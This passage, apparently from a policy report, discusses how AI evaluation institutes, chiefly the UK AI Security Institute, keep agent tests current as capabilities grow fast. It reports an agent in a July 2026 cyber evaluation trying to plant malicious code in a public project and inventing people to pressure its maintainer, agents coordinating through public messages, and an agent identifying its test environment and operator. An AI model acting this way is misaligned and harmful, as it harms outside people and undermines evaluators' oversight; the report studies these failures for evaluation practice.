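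This is good evidence for cheap question sets, but agent tests are a harder case. An institute with 80 cyber tasks and results from ten models has far less data for estimating difficulty. The estimates also come from older models. If a new model can easily do a type of task rated as hard, ten items may be too few to reveal it. Methodologists can reduce this risk by adding some randomly chosen items to every test, though this gives up part of the saving.

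### Reusable infrastructure

Every agent test needs isolated machines, a way to connect the model, and storage for the transcripts. Rebuilding these for each test would waste engineers' time. The AI Security Institute reported that its first test suites took "thousands of hours", and it then spent two years developing a shared technical system.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Engineering Playbook of June 2026 describes this system in five layers and links to the code that AISI has released. A single researcher can adopt one component, and AISI suggests that other organisations use the five layers as a model for their own platform. The playbook complements Inspect, the testing framework that many evaluators already share.

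If two months of a five-month build go to infrastructure, reusing that infrastructure cuts the build to three months. With a four-month doubling time, the frontier then moves by a factor of 1.7 during the build instead of 2.4. The two-month figure is an assumption, and there seem to be no published measurements of how much time the playbook saves. Zero Energy suggests that the saving has limits, because AISI already had its common system when it built the range and still needed five months. Most of that time presumably went to designing and securing a realistic network, which no playbook can do in advance.

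Reused settings can also become outdated. A default that was safe for last year's agents may be dangerous for this year's, and engineers have less reason to examine a setting they didn't choose.

Models may also come to recognise shared environments. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, staff ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research history. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a shared environment could make every institute's results too reassuring. Publishing an environment's code probably makes it easier to recognise, because developers may include the code in their training data.

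### Forecasting a score before the test

Specialists who start building a test today need to know what models will be able to do when the test is finished. A good forecast would keep them from building tasks that will be too easy by then. It would also help an institute decide which models to give its slowest and most careful tests.

Estimates of how fast task length grows have so far been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year. The February estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of 5.9. A designer who relied on the first estimate would have aimed at tasks less than half as long as the second implied, and the next two models exceeded both. AISI warns that its curve "is not a future prediction". De Zoete's surprise at Zero Energy suggests that experts' judgement also lagged behind.

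The uncertainty goes beyond the choice of trend line. AISI found that its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out, which is fairly stable. But that check can only show whether one past model had too much influence on the estimate, not whether progress is about to speed up.

Forecasts are useful for finding faults in an evaluation. If a team expects a new model to solve about 60% of its tasks and it solves 20%, the team should look for refusals, broken tools or sandbagging before it reports the result. This works only if the team also checks results that look normal. Suppose the model's true score is 75% and a broken server lowers it by 15 points. The measured score then matches the forecast, and nobody investigates. Reading a fixed random sample of transcripts from every evaluation would give the team some protection against this.

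An institute could improve its forecasts by recording them as probabilities and scoring them later. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a new model a 10% chance of solving a range that it then solved would score 0.81, while someone who gave it a 50% chance would score 0.25. One forecast proves little, but staff who repeatedly give low probabilities to tasks that new models then solve would know that they are underestimating those models.

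### Help from AI models

AI models can write code for test environments, draft tasks and check configurations. They can also read transcripts, which was important after AISI's July incident, when staff combined automated scanning with their own reading to review all 122 runs within days.

There is less public evidence about building tests. The closest example is a July 2026 exercise in which AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's research platform. Three weeks after AISI described the exercise, its security team discovered the incident in which misconfigured task prompts played a part. Searching the platform's cloud settings would probably not have revealed that kind of error, so the exercise is only weak evidence that models can check the tests themselves.

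Writing tasks faster may only move the delay to review. Suppose a model drafts 400 hacking tasks in a weekend and 10% of them are unsolvable. If a specialist needs two hours to check each task, the review takes 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Without the review, the 40 unsolvable tasks stay in the test and no model can score above 90%. Testers might then mistake that limit for a slowdown in progress.

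Models are probably best at writing simple tasks, because planting a known flaw in a program is easier than finding an unknown one. AI help may therefore produce many tasks that the best models already solve. Zero Energy, by contrast, was valuable because it contained no planted route. There is also a risk that a model will write tasks that resemble its training data and so are unusually familiar to later models from the same developer.

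If a range has no planted route, AISI also cannot use its new check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. A zero score may then mean that the model is weak or that nobody could have succeeded. Human specialists can attempt the range first, but that makes the range take longer to build.

### Looking for new risks

Horizon scanning means looking systematically for risks that may become serious later. It lets specialists start building a test earlier, though the test takes just as long to build. If a test takes five months to build and specialists start three months before officials ask for it, the officials wait two months.

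The AI Security Institute says it uses horizon scanning to choose its research areas. Its May 2025 agenda named AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a subject it was starting to explore, and in December it published its approach to the problem. Its Autonomous Systems team has also tried to identify future AI abilities that would make today's controls ineffective, so it could build tests for them in advance. These examples show that scanning influences the institute's work, but they don't show how many important risks it misses.

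A unit that scans well can still concentrate on the wrong part of a risk. AISI was studying escapes from isolated environments well before the July incident, and in March 2026 it published a benchmark for them, SandboxEscapeBench. But the agents in the July incident used the internet access that AISI had given them rather than escaping.

Scanning can also waste effort if a predicted danger never appears, so an institute might prepare several small, inexpensive pilot tests and expand only those where models begin to succeed. These pilots would be imprecise, and a low score on one could create false confidence.

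### Guidance that stays open to revision

Formal guidance goes out of date too. NIST deals with this by publishing drafts for comment, which evaluators can use while NIST improves them. AISI similarly described its 2025 research agenda as "a snapshot in time".

Publishing drafts gets useful advice out early, but agreeing on even a first version can be slow. The international network published its first best-practice document 20 months after it was founded, which is more than four doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months. For agent tests, NAAIMES refers readers to NIST's draft, an example protocol from METR and two research papers. Evaluators who want advice on the most important current tests therefore have to combine several documents, which different groups may revise at different times.

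Revisable drafts create confusion over which version an evaluator followed, and they let companies treat every inconvenient recommendation as provisional. An institute could therefore mark which recommendations it considers settled, such as keeping full transcripts, and which it expects to change, such as the size of a token budget.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026, AISI's own practice fell behind the models it was testing when agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations. The institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In the most serious of the 19 actions AISI reported in August, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it.

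The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of discovering the problem. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

Much of what went wrong was organisational. AISI was slow to review its old decision to allow open internet access, and staff hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI knew how to apply finer network controls and already did so in all its other evaluations, but its cyber ranges had kept the older arrangement.

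Because a methodology unit sees every team's work, it could keep a list of the assumptions behind each type of test and set a condition for when each assumption expires. For example, permission to use the open internet might lapse whenever the time horizon of the best models has doubled. With a four-month doubling time, this would mean about three reviews a year, which is manageable. But measurements of time horizon are uncertain, so a fixed review date would be a sensible backup.

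The incident also affected the statistics. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were no longer independent, and a success in one may have depended on work done in another. Methods that account for repeated runs of a task do not automatically correct for this, because the order of the runs also matters. Security controls that keep agents apart therefore also protect the validity of the results.

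AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had also worked on how staff make decisions about risks during an evaluation. Teams must now justify internet access for each test instead of getting it by default.

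The pause of about two months was a significant setback. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier advances by a factor of 1.4 in two months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models during that period. Continuing with the old controls would have been worse, but the pause shows that weak security can delay an institute's work more than stronger security would have.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, including how it assesses testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. A second check on risky settings is useful, but it gives a company more influence over how an institute tests its models. An institute that can't get a realistic setting approved may end up with a lower and less informative score.

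### The October statement

On 12 October, less than two weeks after resuming most of its tests, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes a wider version of the same problem. The paper states that rapid progress has "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

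When an institute tests a model shortly before release, the company may already have been using it internally for months. Testing earlier would mean evaluating unfinished checkpoints, and the improvement between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly test results can go out of date. A methodology unit would have to decide how much a model may change before the institute repeats a test. It would also need short tests that are cheap enough to run many times.

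*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) presents AISI's statement as technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. AISI wants to develop best practice with companies and other governments, which it says could later inform formal technical standards. It is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Starting with voluntary practice makes sense when methods are changing this quickly. International technical standards commonly take about three years to agree, which would be more than seven doublings at AISI's February rate. A standard that fixed a particular test or token budget would be obsolete before it took effect, so a standard would last longer if it instead required evaluators to justify their budget, record their settings and review their assumptions. However, a company in a hurry can ignore voluntary guidance.

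### Speed and careful review

When an institute is under pressure to keep up, cutting the review of each evaluation is probably the wrong way to save time in most cases. If the frontier doubles every four months, it advances by about 4% during a week of review and 140% during a five-month build. Shortening builds by a month would therefore help far more than abolishing review entirely.

A smooth growth rate doesn't show that models arrive on particular dates. Review that takes little work on average can still take a great deal in the week before a release.

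Better tests may also take longer to run. AISI warned in a July 2026 briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). For Zero Energy, the price of the model was a minor part of the expense. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for a solution by GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000, while five months of one specialist's time costs AISI more than £40,000. Long runs are a problem mainly because they use up the access period.

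An institute can save time by matching the depth of a review to what has changed. If a team reruns an established test on a new model, a reviewer may only need to check the settings and a sample of transcripts. A new range, a new scoring method or new agent permissions deserve a full review before the model arrives. Tools such as optstop can save some time during the runs, but a small methodology unit will still have to choose which evaluations to examine closely.

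The July incident exposed a weakness in the simpler review. A new model can make a familiar setup dangerous or misleading even when the test itself hasn't changed. Reviewers therefore need to ask for every rerun whether the new model could do something the designers had assumed was impossible. This takes an experienced person perhaps an hour, and it is probably the last check an institute should drop when short of time.
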